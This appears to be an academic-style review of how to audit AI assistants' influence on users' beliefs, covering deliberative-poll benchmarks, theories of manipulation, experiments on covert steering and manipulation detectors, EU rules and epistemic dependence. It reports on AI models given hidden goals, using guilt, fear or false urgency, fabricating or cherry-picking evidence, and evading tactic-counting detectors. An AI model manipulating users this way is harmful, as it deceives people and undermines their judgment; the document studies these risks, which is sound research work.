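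These results concern the assistant, which could inform its users well even if its own beliefs were incoherent. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) examined users instead. It reanalysed repeated human–AI interactions and found that averages hide an important difference between people whose reported beliefs don't change and people whose reported beliefs change by varying amounts. A ratio near 1 could also combine stubborn users with gullible ones, so an auditor should report the two groups separately.

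The coherence test has a more basic limit on political questions. It relies on the fixed ends of a credence, 0 and 100%, to judge whether a change is large. Augenblick and Rabin prove that without such information about scale, any sequence of expected values could come from a perfectly rational person. Support for a wealth tax on a scale from 0 to 10 isn't a credence, so $p(1-p)$ has no meaning for it. The test suits disputed predictions, such as whether the tax would raise money, much better than opinions about whether it would be fair.

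### Deliberative polling

A *deliberative poll* surveys a random sample of people before and after they receive a balanced briefing, discuss the issue in groups and question experts. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s, and organisers have run it more than 150 times in some 50 countries. It is meant to estimate what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and resources to consider it properly.

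Philosophers often appeal to what people would conclude under ideal conditions. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) argue that researchers can replace some of these thought experiments with real experiments, by giving people better conditions for deliberation and observing what they decide. This resembles a public version of reflective endorsement, except that participants reflect before the AI influences them.

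In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) use such polls as a standard for AI influence. If conversations with an AI change opinions in roughly the way a deliberative poll does, they take this as some evidence that the influence is acceptable, but they see cause for concern if the changes run in opposite directions. The standard comes from four American polls with 2,460 participants in total. The proposal counts below come from the full list in the paper's supplement.

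| Poll | Participants | Proposals | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room, 2019 | 523 | 9 | Taxes and benefits |
| America in One Room: Climate and Energy, 2021 | 962 | 12 | Emission targets and energy sources |
| America in One Room: Democratic Reform, 2022 | 582 | 8 | Voting rules |
| Meta Community Forum, 2023 | 393 | 36 | How AI chatbots should behave |

The team then recruited 4,088 Americans online and gave each of them one of 12 topics, which together covered 65 proposals. Participants rated their support for the proposals from 0 to 10, chatted with an AI and rated them again. The AI was GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic and were encouraged to explore their own views, while a control group talked about travel. The researchers didn't instruct the models to persuade.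 In the topic discussions, they told the models only not to reveal their name or maker.

The discussions lasted about 10 minutes. Individual ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on the America in One Room proposals and 1.30 on those about chatbots. These averages count changes in either direction, so they include the random variation that occurs when people answer the same question twice.

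For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after the chats with the average change in the original poll. The two were positively associated, both for the America in One Room proposals (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). The association also held within political parties and among people with similar initial attitudes. They found no significant association in the control group (p = 0.46 and 0.26), which matters because using a chatbot could itself change what people think about chatbots, the subject of more than half the proposals.

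The control result is weaker than it looks because the control group had only about 85 people per topic, compared with about 255 in the discussion group. Its averages were therefore noisier, which would have made an association harder to find. A direct test of whether the two groups' associations differed would be more convincing.

A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the changes or reveal a slant common to all the proposals. Suppose a deliberative poll changes support for three proposals by +1, 0 and −1 points. Changes of +2, +1 and 0 after AI chats would correlate perfectly with the poll's, even though the AI left support for every proposal one point higher than deliberation did. Changes of +3, 0 and −3 would also correlate perfectly, despite being three times as large. An auditor should therefore report the average gap between the two sets of changes as well as the correlation.

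### Similar models, persistent divisions

The six models had very similar effects. They differed significantly on only one topic, emission targets (p = 0.01), and one such result among 12 tests would occur by chance about 11% of the time. But each model discussed each topic with only about 43 people, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences. Similarity is also only partly reassuring, because all six models could share the same bias. Participants noticed differences in style. They rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most measures, but there was no matching difference in how far their opinions moved.

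Opinions became less spread out in the original polls, where the standard deviation fell by 0.13 points, but more spread out after the AI chats, where it rose by 0.11 for the America in One Room proposals and 0.10 for those about chatbots. The rise was statistically significant, but the difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07), so some of the rise may have nothing to do with the AI. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and grew by only 0.03 after the chats.

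Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible cause, since a chatbot may agree with people more readily than their political opponents would, but they didn't test this. It could also be that nobody in a private chat has to listen to an opponent.

Changes in the average and spread of opinion still miss part of what deliberation does. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring whether deliberation reshuffles who agrees with whom. If everyone's support rises by one point, the ranking from strongest opponent to strongest supporter stays the same, but the average may rise just as much when some people reverse their views and the ranking changes a great deal. An AI could match a poll's average shift without reshuffling who agrees with whom.

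### Judging the process instead of the conclusion

An *outcome standard* judges influence by where beliefs end up, as a Brier score does. A *procedural standard* judges it by whether people reached their beliefs through an acceptable process. Hewitt and colleagues give three reasons for choosing deliberative polling as that process. People can accept deliberative polling without first agreeing on which way opinions should move. Participants learn facts and hear opposing arguments. And they change their minds mainly for reasons they recognise, so the process respects their autonomy.

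A conservative and a progressive who disagree about wealth taxes might still agree that a balanced weekend of discussion is a fair way to decide. Without such a standard, an auditor would have to decide which political direction is right or penalise every change of opinion, which would reward assistants for keeping people ignorant.

However, DeliberationBench checks whether an AI's users moved toward conclusions similar to those produced by a trusted process, not how the AI changed their minds. In practice, it works like an outcome standard whose answer key comes from a poll. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt accept in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that a model could move people in the right direction for the wrong reasons, by giving faulty arguments or only one side of the story. They recommend also checking models for accuracy and for whether they represent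 different viewpoints fairly.

A deliberative poll about one drug would probably not distinguish the five hypothetical assistants. Suppose the poll asked whether the health service should pay for the drug, and its briefing covered the same trials that A described. Support would probably rise in the poll, and it would also rise among the users of all five assistants, even B's, who had heard about a made-up trial. The comparison would at least be fair to E, since the poll's experts would have relied on the same misleading evidence. B and C would stand out only across many drugs, when they kept raising support for ones that deliberation had made people doubt.

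The paper sets out further limits. Experts choose what goes into the briefings, and nobody can do that from a completely neutral position. The ideal of free and equal discussion comes from Western liberal democracy, and other traditions may have different ideas of good influence. All the data come from the United States. Polls also go out of date, which is why the team left out immigration. An AI might sometimes do better than a poll, for instance by supplying an important fact that the briefing missed, and penalizing it for diverging from the poll would then be a mistake.

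For these reasons, Kroner Dale and colleagues don't want developers to train models toward the benchmark, and they don't regard a perfect correlation as the ideal. They treat a correlation of zero or below as a warning to investigate. Hewitt and colleagues would be especially suspicious of a divergence that benefits the company behind the model. Using the benchmark as a warning seems right, because a poll of a few hundred people is too imprecise to be an exact target, and another random sample might have shifted somewhat differently.

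Running human experiments for every new model would be expensive, so the team plans to screen models with simulated users and test real people only when something looks unusual. The simulations will need careful checking because, in *Can LLMs deliberate?*, groups of language models expressed fewer perspectives than human groups (6.5 against 18.8), and deliberation increased the spread of the models' views but reduced it among humans.

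### Does deliberation improve opinions?

The comparison assumes that opinions in a deliberative poll change mainly because of information and good arguments, which critics doubt. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2000) examined how discussion can drive groups to extremes. As a group polarises, members may become reluctant to mention information that contradicts the emerging consensus, so everyone hears a biased selection of arguments.

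Luskin, Sood and colleagues examine this criticism in *Deliberative Distortions?*, using 2,601 pairings of a discussion group with an issue, from 21 deliberative polls. Fishkin, who invented the method, is a co-author, so the paper is partly a defence of his own work. They test for three possible distortions, in which opinions might become more alike, move toward the nearer extreme, or move toward the views of socially advantaged members. They argue that any one group may show these patterns however good its discussion is, so only the distribution over many groups can reveal a systematic fault. Evidence from outside Fishkin's circle also suggests that discussion needn't polarise people. In *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019) developed a statistical method for separating persuasion from polarisation and applied it to a large randomised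 experiment.

Hewitt and colleagues treat the narrowing of opinion in deliberative polls as a benefit that the AI chats failed to provide, but conformity would also narrow opinion. If participants softened their views to get along with the group, an AI that left people's disagreements intact would be doing nothing wrong.

The political scientist Arthur Lupia also objected that a before-and-after comparison doesn't show which part of the event changed people's minds, whether the briefing, the experts, the discussion or even the conversations over dinner, which nobody balances. He wanted comparisons with other sources, such as newspapers, and with non-participants weeks and months later. Without these, a poll might record only a passing mood. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) partly addresses the last point by following up one year after a large deliberation. The same criticism applies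 to DeliberationBench, whose participants answered right after a 10-minute chat, so matching a poll's immediate effects doesn't show that either change will last.

Practical problems remain even if the principle is sound. According to a commentary in openDemocracy, a moderator with written ground rules does a lot to reduce inequalities of status, but the quality of moderation varies considerably. Its other criticism is that groups spend too much time preparing questions for the experts and too little working through their own views after hearing the answers. A benchmark built from such a poll has the same weaknesses.

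These criticisms weaken the case for using a poll to settle factual questions, but they don't show that people would do better to form their opinions alone. If a briefing says a wealth tax would raise twice as much as it really would, even a fair discussion will spread the error, and an assistant that gives the right figure will appear to have pushed people the wrong way. An auditor can reduce this risk by checking people's beliefs about revenue against the best evidence and using the poll only as a comparison for their views on fairness.

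## Judging how the influence was exerted

An AI can shift opinions in the same direction as a fair public debate would while using faulty arguments. To notice this, an auditor has to look at what the AI did in the conversation, regardless of what the user ended up believing. The auditor then needs a way to tell manipulative methods from acceptable ones, and philosophers haven't agreed on one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why it is hard to define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, although this is the obvious idea. Read strictly, the definition covers little besides hypnosis and subliminal messages, since someone who gives in to nagging is still thinking about what to do. Broadening it to any non-rational influence would also include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Three more precise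 accounts avoid some of these problems.

### Hidden, faulty or indifferent

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. One of their test cases is a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level so that people will choose it without thinking. They consider this plausibly manipulative, unlike a nutrition label, which encourages people to stop and reflect. They add that manipulative food placement can still be justified if it does enough good.

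Robert Noggle defines manipulation by the mental state that the manipulator tries to produce. He holds that beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters for the decision. Manipulating someone means trying to make them fall short of these standards. Shakespeare's Iago does this when he leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious without good reason. An assistant could do it with an accurate statistic, by dwelling on a one-in-a-million side effect until the user can think of little else. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this kind of account the most influential but rejects it.

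Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* focuses on the manipulator's attitude. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, but doesn't care whether the chosen method shows that person any reasons for it. Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* gives the example of people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. They may not want anyone to believe a falsehood, but they choose the story without caring whether it gives readers a reason to believe anything. Klenk first called this attitude carelessness, then switched to indifference because many manipulators plan their schemes with great care.

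Klenk's definition is so broad that parents who use whatever method gets a small child to put on a coat may count as manipulators. Klenk accepts this because, on this view, manipulation is often permissible.

### Open emotional pressure

These accounts disagree most clearly about open pressure. Klenk discusses the philosopher Anne Barnhill's example of Janice, who has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous and spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks it should. Janice cancels the trip.

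Many people would call this manipulative, though Mike hides nothing. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who seem to use guilt openly have usually tried to conceal it and failed. They say that, strictly speaking, manipulation succeeds only when the target is unaware of it, because someone who notices an influence can allow for it when deciding. Klenk objects that whether Mike manipulates Janice shouldn't depend on how perceptive she is. If it did, governments could try to end manipulation by teaching the public to spot it, without acting against the manipulators.

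In the book-shopping experiment, warnings and "Sponsored" labels left most of the chatbot's effect in place, which gives Klenk some support. If manipulation has to be hidden, labels could end it while leaving most of the influence. But the experiment wasn't a clean test, because many shoppers still didn't work out which books the chatbot was promoting.

Whether Mike is manipulating Janice on Noggle's account depends on whose standards apply, and philosophers who favour this approach disagree about that. Mike thinks the guilt is appropriate, so by his own standards he isn't trying to produce a faulty emotion. He is trying to produce one by an objective standard if a holiday doesn't deserve that much guilt. In 2025 Noggle widened the account to include pressure that makes people act against their own better judgment. Mike would then be manipulating Janice if she cancelled while still thinking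 she ought to go.

Klenk counts Mike as a manipulator because he pressures Janice to stay at home by making her feel guilty about her parents' distress. One could reply that their distress is a real reason for her to stay, and that Mike is telling her about it, even if he does so relentlessly. On Klenk's definition, whether Mike manipulates Janice depends on whether he would have used the guilt even if it had shown her no reason to stay.

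Some philosophers conclude that no definition of manipulation will fit every case. Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it matters more to identify the specific feature that makes an influence look manipulative and ask whether that feature is objectionable. Tests that count manipulative tactics take a similar approach.

### When nobody intended to manipulate

Software makes intention harder to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different notifications and layouts and keeps those that increase a behaviour such as time spent on a platform. The algorithm might settle on messages that make people feel guilty about leaving, though nobody chose guilt as a method. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, so their account fits this case poorly. Klenk's fits better, because designers who never checked how the algorithm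 got its results were indifferent to whether it gave people reasons.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) focuses on cases where a system manipulates people without its designers intending it. The paper describes four axes along which definitions of manipulation vary.

| Axis | What it covers | A way to measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
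| Incentives | Whether changing people would increase the system's reward in training | Draw a diagram of causes and look for a path from the system's actions, through the person, to the reward | Systems don't always act on their incentives |
| Intent | Whether the system plans how its behaviour will serve an objective | Alter the effects of its actions and see whether it adapts to keep its influence | Researchers disagree about what counts as planning |
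| Covertness | How far people are unaware of the way the system is trying to change them | Ask them, or test how well they understand the system | People may be mistaken, and the question may prompt them to say yes |
| Harm | Whether people end up worse off than they would have been | Compare them with people in a baseline situation | Someone has to choose the baseline and decide which changes are bad |

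An audit of a shopping assistant could start with its incentives, since these depend on how the company trained it. If the company rewarded it for sales, its answers can affect its reward by changing what customers believe. This shows a risk of manipulation but not that the assistant has manipulated anyone. A system can also manipulate without such an incentive, by imitating manipulative writing in its training data.

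Leaving intent out of a definition of manipulation makes it too broad, according to Carroll and colleagues. It would cover a system that tries actions at random during training and once, by accident, does something covert, harmful and rewarding. Leaving out harm is worse, because software that chooses maths exercises to help students learn would count as manipulative if all intentional influence were treated as manipulation, as some researchers have proposed.

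They also think manipulation probably has to be covert. They call an influence persuasion if people know about it and accept it, and coercion if people know about it and don't accept it. Mike's guilt trip fits neither category well. Janice hardly welcomed it, so it wasn't clearly persuasion. But the same paper cites a definition of coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable choice, and Janice could still have gone to New York.

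### Counting manipulative tactics

Akbulut and colleagues turned these ideas into a measurement in the Google DeepMind studies introduced in the first section. They distinguish *process harm* from *outcome harm*. In their view, manipulation always causes process harm because it undermines a person's ability to reason, while outcome harm depends on whether the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. They estimate process harm by counting manipulative tactics in the model's replies. As a proxy for outcome harm, they record changes in people's beliefs and behaviour, such as giving up part of a bonus to support a cause.

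The nine studies, on policy, finance and health, had 3,749 participants in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. The model argued covertly for one option in every chat. The researchers call this *explicit steering* when the model's instructions also called for manipulative tactics, and *non-explicit steering* when they didn't. The control group's information cards were one-sided too, so the studies compare ways of arguing for an option, without a neutral source.

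The team looked for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

A language model identified these tactics in the policy chats, after the researchers had compared its judgments with human labels on 499 replies. It found them in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. If the tactics were spread evenly, someone who received five replies would have an 84% chance of seeing at least one under explicit steering and a 37% chance under non-explicit steering. The tactics probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures. Even so, the non-explicit group received a fair amount of manipulation, which makes it harder to detect any extra effect of the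 tactics.

The researchers recorded separately whether people moved further in the direction they already leaned and whether they crossed to the other side.

| Domain | Chats compared with cards | Explicit compared with non-explicit steering |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both chats changed more people's beliefs | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both chats changed more people's beliefs | Strengthened more people's existing leanings, but did not significantly change how many switched sides |
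| Health | Non-explicit steering strengthened fewer people's leanings | Made more people switch sides |

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative tactics doesn't consistently predict success. That wording is suitably cautious, because instructing the model to manipulate did sometimes help in finance and health. But they counted tactics only in the policy chats, where they had validated the automated judge. In finance and health, they compared two sets of instructions without measuring how often the model used the tactics.

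The researchers' second explanation for the odd health result, besides the unusually persuasive cards, is that the model's safety training may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. Participants did find it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. But health was also the only subject on which explicit steering made significantly more people switch sides than non-explicit steering did.

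People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it made them doubt their surroundings or maligned others. The model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, in which case the resistance would explain both the tactic and its failure, so the correlation doesn't show that frightening people backfires. The researchers also present these correlations as exploratory and didn't correct them for the number of comparisons.

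Results from one country may not hold in another. India differed significantly from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while those two differed from each other in only 5 of 14.

A more basic problem is that the list of tactics omits the covert goal. Participants in both chats thought they were learning about a topic and didn't know the model was working toward a conclusion chosen in advance. Under the account that Susser and colleagues defend, this concealment could make even a polite, factual reply part of a manipulative conversation, though the reply would add nothing to the count of tactics.

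### Manipulation detectors and belief change

*The Hidden Puppet Master* tested what happens when a model giving ordinary advice has a hidden goal. American and British participants asked GPT-4o questions such as whether to start investing or whether companies can be trusted with personal data. In some conversations the model had a harmful hidden goal, such as making the user dependent on it, encouraging overwork or promoting expensive products. In others the goal was benign, such as encouraging independence or pointing out cheaper options, and some conversations had no hidden goal. The model also tailored some conversations to a profile of the user. Participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

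This design separates the method of influence from its moral value. A hidden attempt to save someone money is still manipulation on some accounts, though most people would object to it less than to a hidden attempt to sell them something.

The researchers then applied the prompts from four existing detection methods to every conversation and compared the nine scores with the size of each person's belief change. Eight of the correlations lay between −0.05 and 0.04. With 1,035 people, the margin of error is about 0.06, so any real link with these scores must be weak. The ninth score, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of 0.137. Even this accounts for less than 2% of the variation in belief change, and the rating doesn't measure manipulation in particular.

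The near-zero correlations have at least two possible explanations. Manipulative language may not change beliefs much more than ordinary advice does, or the detectors may have missed the manipulation that mattered. The correlations can't distinguish between these explanations because they compare the detectors' results with belief change, not with the goals the researchers assigned.

The outcome was also raw influence, which includes learning from good advice and random variation in answering twice. Beliefs rose by an average of 3.3 points, but the standard deviation of individual changes was about 22 points. A modest push toward the hidden goal would be hard to detect amid that variation. Measuring movement toward the goal and comparing it with conversations that had no hidden goal would better test whether manipulative tactics work.

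Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict each person's final belief. Their predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. But the models had seen the person's starting belief and everything the person wrote, and people often show in their replies that they are being persuaded. An auditor who has only the AI's side of the conversation could not expect to do as well.

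### Attempts that fail

Suppose an assistant tries to frighten someone into taking a drug, and they laugh it off. Whether the assistant has wronged them depends on why manipulation is wrong. One explanation, which draws on Kant, is that the manipulator treats a person as a device to operate instead of someone to reason with, which is just as disrespectful when the attempt fails. If manipulation is wrong because it damages people's autonomy, a failed attempt does much less damage. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that even successful manipulation may leave autonomy intact, so whether a technology reduces autonomy has to be tested.

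Harm to the target can't fully explain what is wrong with manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of manipulating a woman into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner. This seems acceptable overall, but helping her without manipulation would still have been better.

A count of manipulative tactics is worth keeping if manipulation is wrong because it is disrespectful, since the count then measures something that matters in itself. But because the count failed to predict belief change, auditors can't use it in place of experiments with people. That failure is much more worrying if the main concern is what happens to users, because a company could remove every appeal to fear from its chatbot, report a large improvement and leave its influence on customers unchanged.

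Both concerns are reasonable, and Akbulut and colleagues are right to report the two measures separately. In a combined score, a model's low success rate could offset a failing on the other measure, and readers couldn't tell which problem the developer had fixed.

### The EU's rules and developers' policies

The European Union's AI Act gives most weight to outcomes. Article 5 bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, as Akbulut and colleagues point out. A guilt trip that costs someone a few euros would probably be lawful under this article. One that was likely to cause significant harm could be illegal even if a particular user resisted it.

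The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret these bans. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a banned system must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and the distortion must go beyond "lawful persuasion". Because an effect is enough, a company can't avoid the ban just by showing that it didn't intend the distortion. But the test concerns behaviour, so an assistant that misleads people without changing what they do seems to fall outside it. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the guidelines are not legally binding, according to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*.

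Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that these rules will struggle with harm that builds up slowly. A chatbot could deepen someone's low mood over months through conversations that each seem insignificant. The Act covers cumulative harm, but a regulator would find little to act on in any single conversation. Krook also doubts that telling people they are talking to an AI will protect them, because they can still become closely attached to it and some evidence suggests that such labels increase trust.

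Developers have begun to address manipulation in their documents. Akbulut and colleagues cite Meta's model card for Llama 3, which describes the model and its testing, and OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Google DeepMind published some results from its own evaluation in the Gemini 3 Pro model card and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks.

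Developers have a practical reason to judge methods as well as outcomes. Before release, they can observe what a model says but can't observe how it will affect millions of users, and it would be unethical to run an experiment that caused significant harm to find out. If they judge methods, they can reject a model for using false urgency long before a regulator could show that it had harmed anyone.

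### What the accounts imply for the five assistants

| Assistant | Hidden influence? | Attempt to produce a faulty mental state? | Indifferent to giving reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: evidence on both sides | No | No | No |
| B: invented trial | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C: only favourable facts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D: bare correct verdict | No | No | Probably not |
| E: fair account, false conclusion | No | No | No |

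B and C both count as manipulative on all three accounts, assuming each was built to promote the drug. Both conceal how they handled the evidence. C is harder to classify under Klenk's definition because it gives people real reasons. But it picks those reasons for their effect, and would have looked for favourable facts even if the drug were useless. Checking each claim separately misses this kind of paltering.

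Under Noggle's account, E is not manipulative because it was trying to inform people and had no way of knowing that the evidence was misleading. A version of the account that considered only whether users ended up with a false belief would wrongly classify E as manipulative, which is a good reason to include what the influencer was trying to do.

An automated count of the eight tactics would probably not flag B or C, because the list includes neither invented trials nor omissions. An auditor would have to add checks for fabrication and selective evidence. Both assistants are manipulative on all three accounts, but Article 5 might not cover them either, because their drug works and significant harm would be hard to prove.

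D gives its users the verdict they asked for and hides nothing about it. Klenk's definition comes closest to counting this as manipulation, because D shows them none of the evidence, but a reliable source's word is itself a reason to believe something. D would be manipulative if its makers had chosen to leave out the evidence only because bare verdicts keep people coming back. Otherwise D has manipulated nobody, and an auditor who examined its answer would find no sign that its users had stopped checking.

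## Accurate answers that weaken the user's own judgment

Assistant D gives its users a correct verdict without steering or manipulating them. But they have stopped checking what it tells them, and they may eventually forget how to check it.

Informing and steering both describe how a belief changed, but D also changes how its users will judge the next claim they come across. There is a case for a third category, for influence that makes beliefs more accurate without deception but leaves people less able or less willing to judge without the source. This kind of reliance is *epistemic dependence*. The category overlaps with informing, because an answer can give good evidence and still have this effect. Even A could make its users dependent if its summaries were so good that they stopped reading trial reports.

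### Trust, skill, checking and shared errors

Complaints about dependence on AI often run together four things that need different tests.

| What happens | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| People trust a reliable source | A patient accepts D's verdicts because D is usually right | Compare how often people follow D with how often D is right |
| People lose a skill | The patient can no longer tell a good trial from a bad one | Give them new questions without D |
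| People stop checking | The patient could read the trial report but doesn't bother | Make D wrong on some questions and count how many users notice |
| People share one source's errors | D is wrong about a drug, and so are all its users | Count how often different users make the same mistake |

Each can occur without the others. A pharmacist may trust D's advice on doses and still work out the dose herself when an answer looks odd. A doctor may be able to read a scan but stop looking closely because the software has always been right. Trusting a reliable source is usually sensible, so a measure that counted it as harm would penalise assistants for being reliable.

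### Accuracy with the AI and after its withdrawal

The basic measurement has two parts. Researchers randomly assign people to use an AI or not, test both groups while the first has the AI, then test both again when nobody has it:

$$G = a_{\text{AI}} - a_{\text{control}}, \qquad R = u_{\text{AI}} - u_{\text{control}}$$

Here $a$ is each group's average accuracy in the first test, and $u$ is its average accuracy in the second, unaided test. $G$ is the gain from having the AI, and $R$ is the effect that remains after the AI is removed.

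Suppose both groups start at 60% accuracy. The AI group rises to 80% with the AI and drops to 55% without it, while the control group stays at 60% throughout. Then $G$ is +20 points and $R$ is −5. The AI group's accuracy falls by 25 points when the AI is removed, but 20 of those points reflect losing the AI's help, and only the other five suggest that people got worse.

Without a control group, even the five points would be hard to interpret. The AI group's unaided score is 55% in every row below.

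| Control group's later score | $R$ | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −5 | Using the AI made people worse |
| 65% | −10 | The control group also improved by practising |
| 55% | 0 | The second test was harder, or everyone was tired |

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, sets out a fuller version for people checking whether claims are true. Trattner recommends two comparison groups, one that practises without AI and one that does something unrelated. In an invented example, people later score 70% after practising with AI, 70% after practising alone and 60% after no practice. The AI users learned as much as those who practised alone, but they would look dependent if researchers measured only how much their accuracy dropped without the AI. Like the audit described earlier, Trattner's protocol includes a delayed test without AI, but this test uses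 only new claims and takes place after perhaps one or two weeks. Researchers should state whether people may use a search engine during the test, since people who lose access to an AI assistant can usually still search the internet.

In the worked case, the AI still raises users' overall accuracy if it is available for more than one question in five (at exactly one in five, 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 55% = 60%). This assumes that every question matters equally and that the AI stays as accurate as it was.

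Users of D would probably have a positive $G$ and a negative $R$. Users of A and E might have a positive $R$, because they have practised weighing evidence from trials. Users of B and C are harder to predict, because an invented or one-sided case teaches little about judging trials but doesn't necessarily stop anyone from checking.

### Talking about fake news for four weeks

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI that corrects people's beliefs also teaches them to spot fake news. In each of three sessions over four weeks, participants judged four headline-image pairs, half of them fake, discussed them with GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone. Unlike D, the AI gave reasons. It had web search and instructions to persuade people of the correct answer, and the researchers removed the items it got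 wrong before the study.

Participants were about 21 points more accurate after the conversations than before them. But when they judged new items alone right afterwards, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first. They got worse at recognising fake items, while their accuracy on real ones barely changed.

By the fourth week, scores from the start of each session had fallen by a smaller amount, 6.8 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7. If people had lost the skill for good, they should have scored much worse at the start of later sessions. Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger fall came partly from tiredness or short-term reliance on the AI, from which people partly recovered between sessions.

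The study had no control group, which the paper lists as a limitation, so we can't calculate $R$. People who judged news for a month without AI might also have got worse, perhaps from boredom. The final analysis includes only 67 of the 105 people recruited. The evidence does support the modest conclusion that participants didn't noticeably improve, but they had discussed only eight items with the AI before the last session, which is little practice at spotting fakes.

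Users' own reports are a poor way to detect dependence. Rani and colleagues classified 27% of their participants as people who began sceptical and came to believe that the AI was teaching them. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had played a game with AI help rated their later unaided play as more successful than a control group rated its own, though they did not play reliably better.

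### Fewer people answer "I don't know"

People who stop admitting ignorance lose a useful safeguard, even if they know as much as before. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

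In the paid conditions, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows shares of all questions, without and with access to the AI.

| Experiment | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI | 36% → 6% | – |
| 1b: prerecorded AI answers | 44% → 3% | – |
| 2: unpaid | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
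| 2: paid | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3: unpaid | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3: paid, with a reminder at each question | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4: unpaid, advice shown automatically | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4: paid, advice shown automatically | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

People gave fewer correct answers with the AI, so besides filling gaps in their knowledge, it must have led them to give up some answers they would otherwise have got right. In the paid part of the third experiment, the average person lost about 3 cents over the six questions without the AI and 36 cents with it, though declining every question would have cost nothing.

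In the second experiment, average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100 without payment, and from 38 to 74 with it. Payment made people ask the AI slightly less often and get more answers right. Evidently they could still judge for themselves to some extent, and did so more when paid. The experiments therefore show people becoming less willing to rely on their own judgment, not losing the ability to do so.

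Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the AI. Several newer models consistently failed only the hardest question and often answered the others correctly, so someone used to those models had some reason to trust the advice. The payment rule also made it sensible to answer when more than 50% confident, so if people really were 74% confident, they were right to answer, and their mistake was trusting this AI so much.

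According to the paper, nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. With such an AI, fewer of these answers might be an improvement. The experiments therefore don't show that accurate answers harm judgment, but they suggest what D's users might do when D is wrong.

### Controlled trials, longer studies and contrary results

The clearest evidence of a loss comes from randomised trials in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). In one, people solved 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, which already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and the control group 74%. However, the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems,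 and the AI could help weak participants reach that number.

A second trial fixed this flaw by using an unaided test at the start to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank but remained statistically significant, with the AI group answering 71% of the problems correctly and the control group 77%. The AI group also skipped 10% of the problems, compared with 7% in the control group. That difference wasn't significant, but if it was real, skipping could explain at most half of the gap in correct answers. Participants received the same pay whatever they answered, so some may have seen no reason to try. The test came immediately afterwards, when the control group had just practised on 11 problems, so a few missed minutes of practice may explain much of the AI group's lower score.

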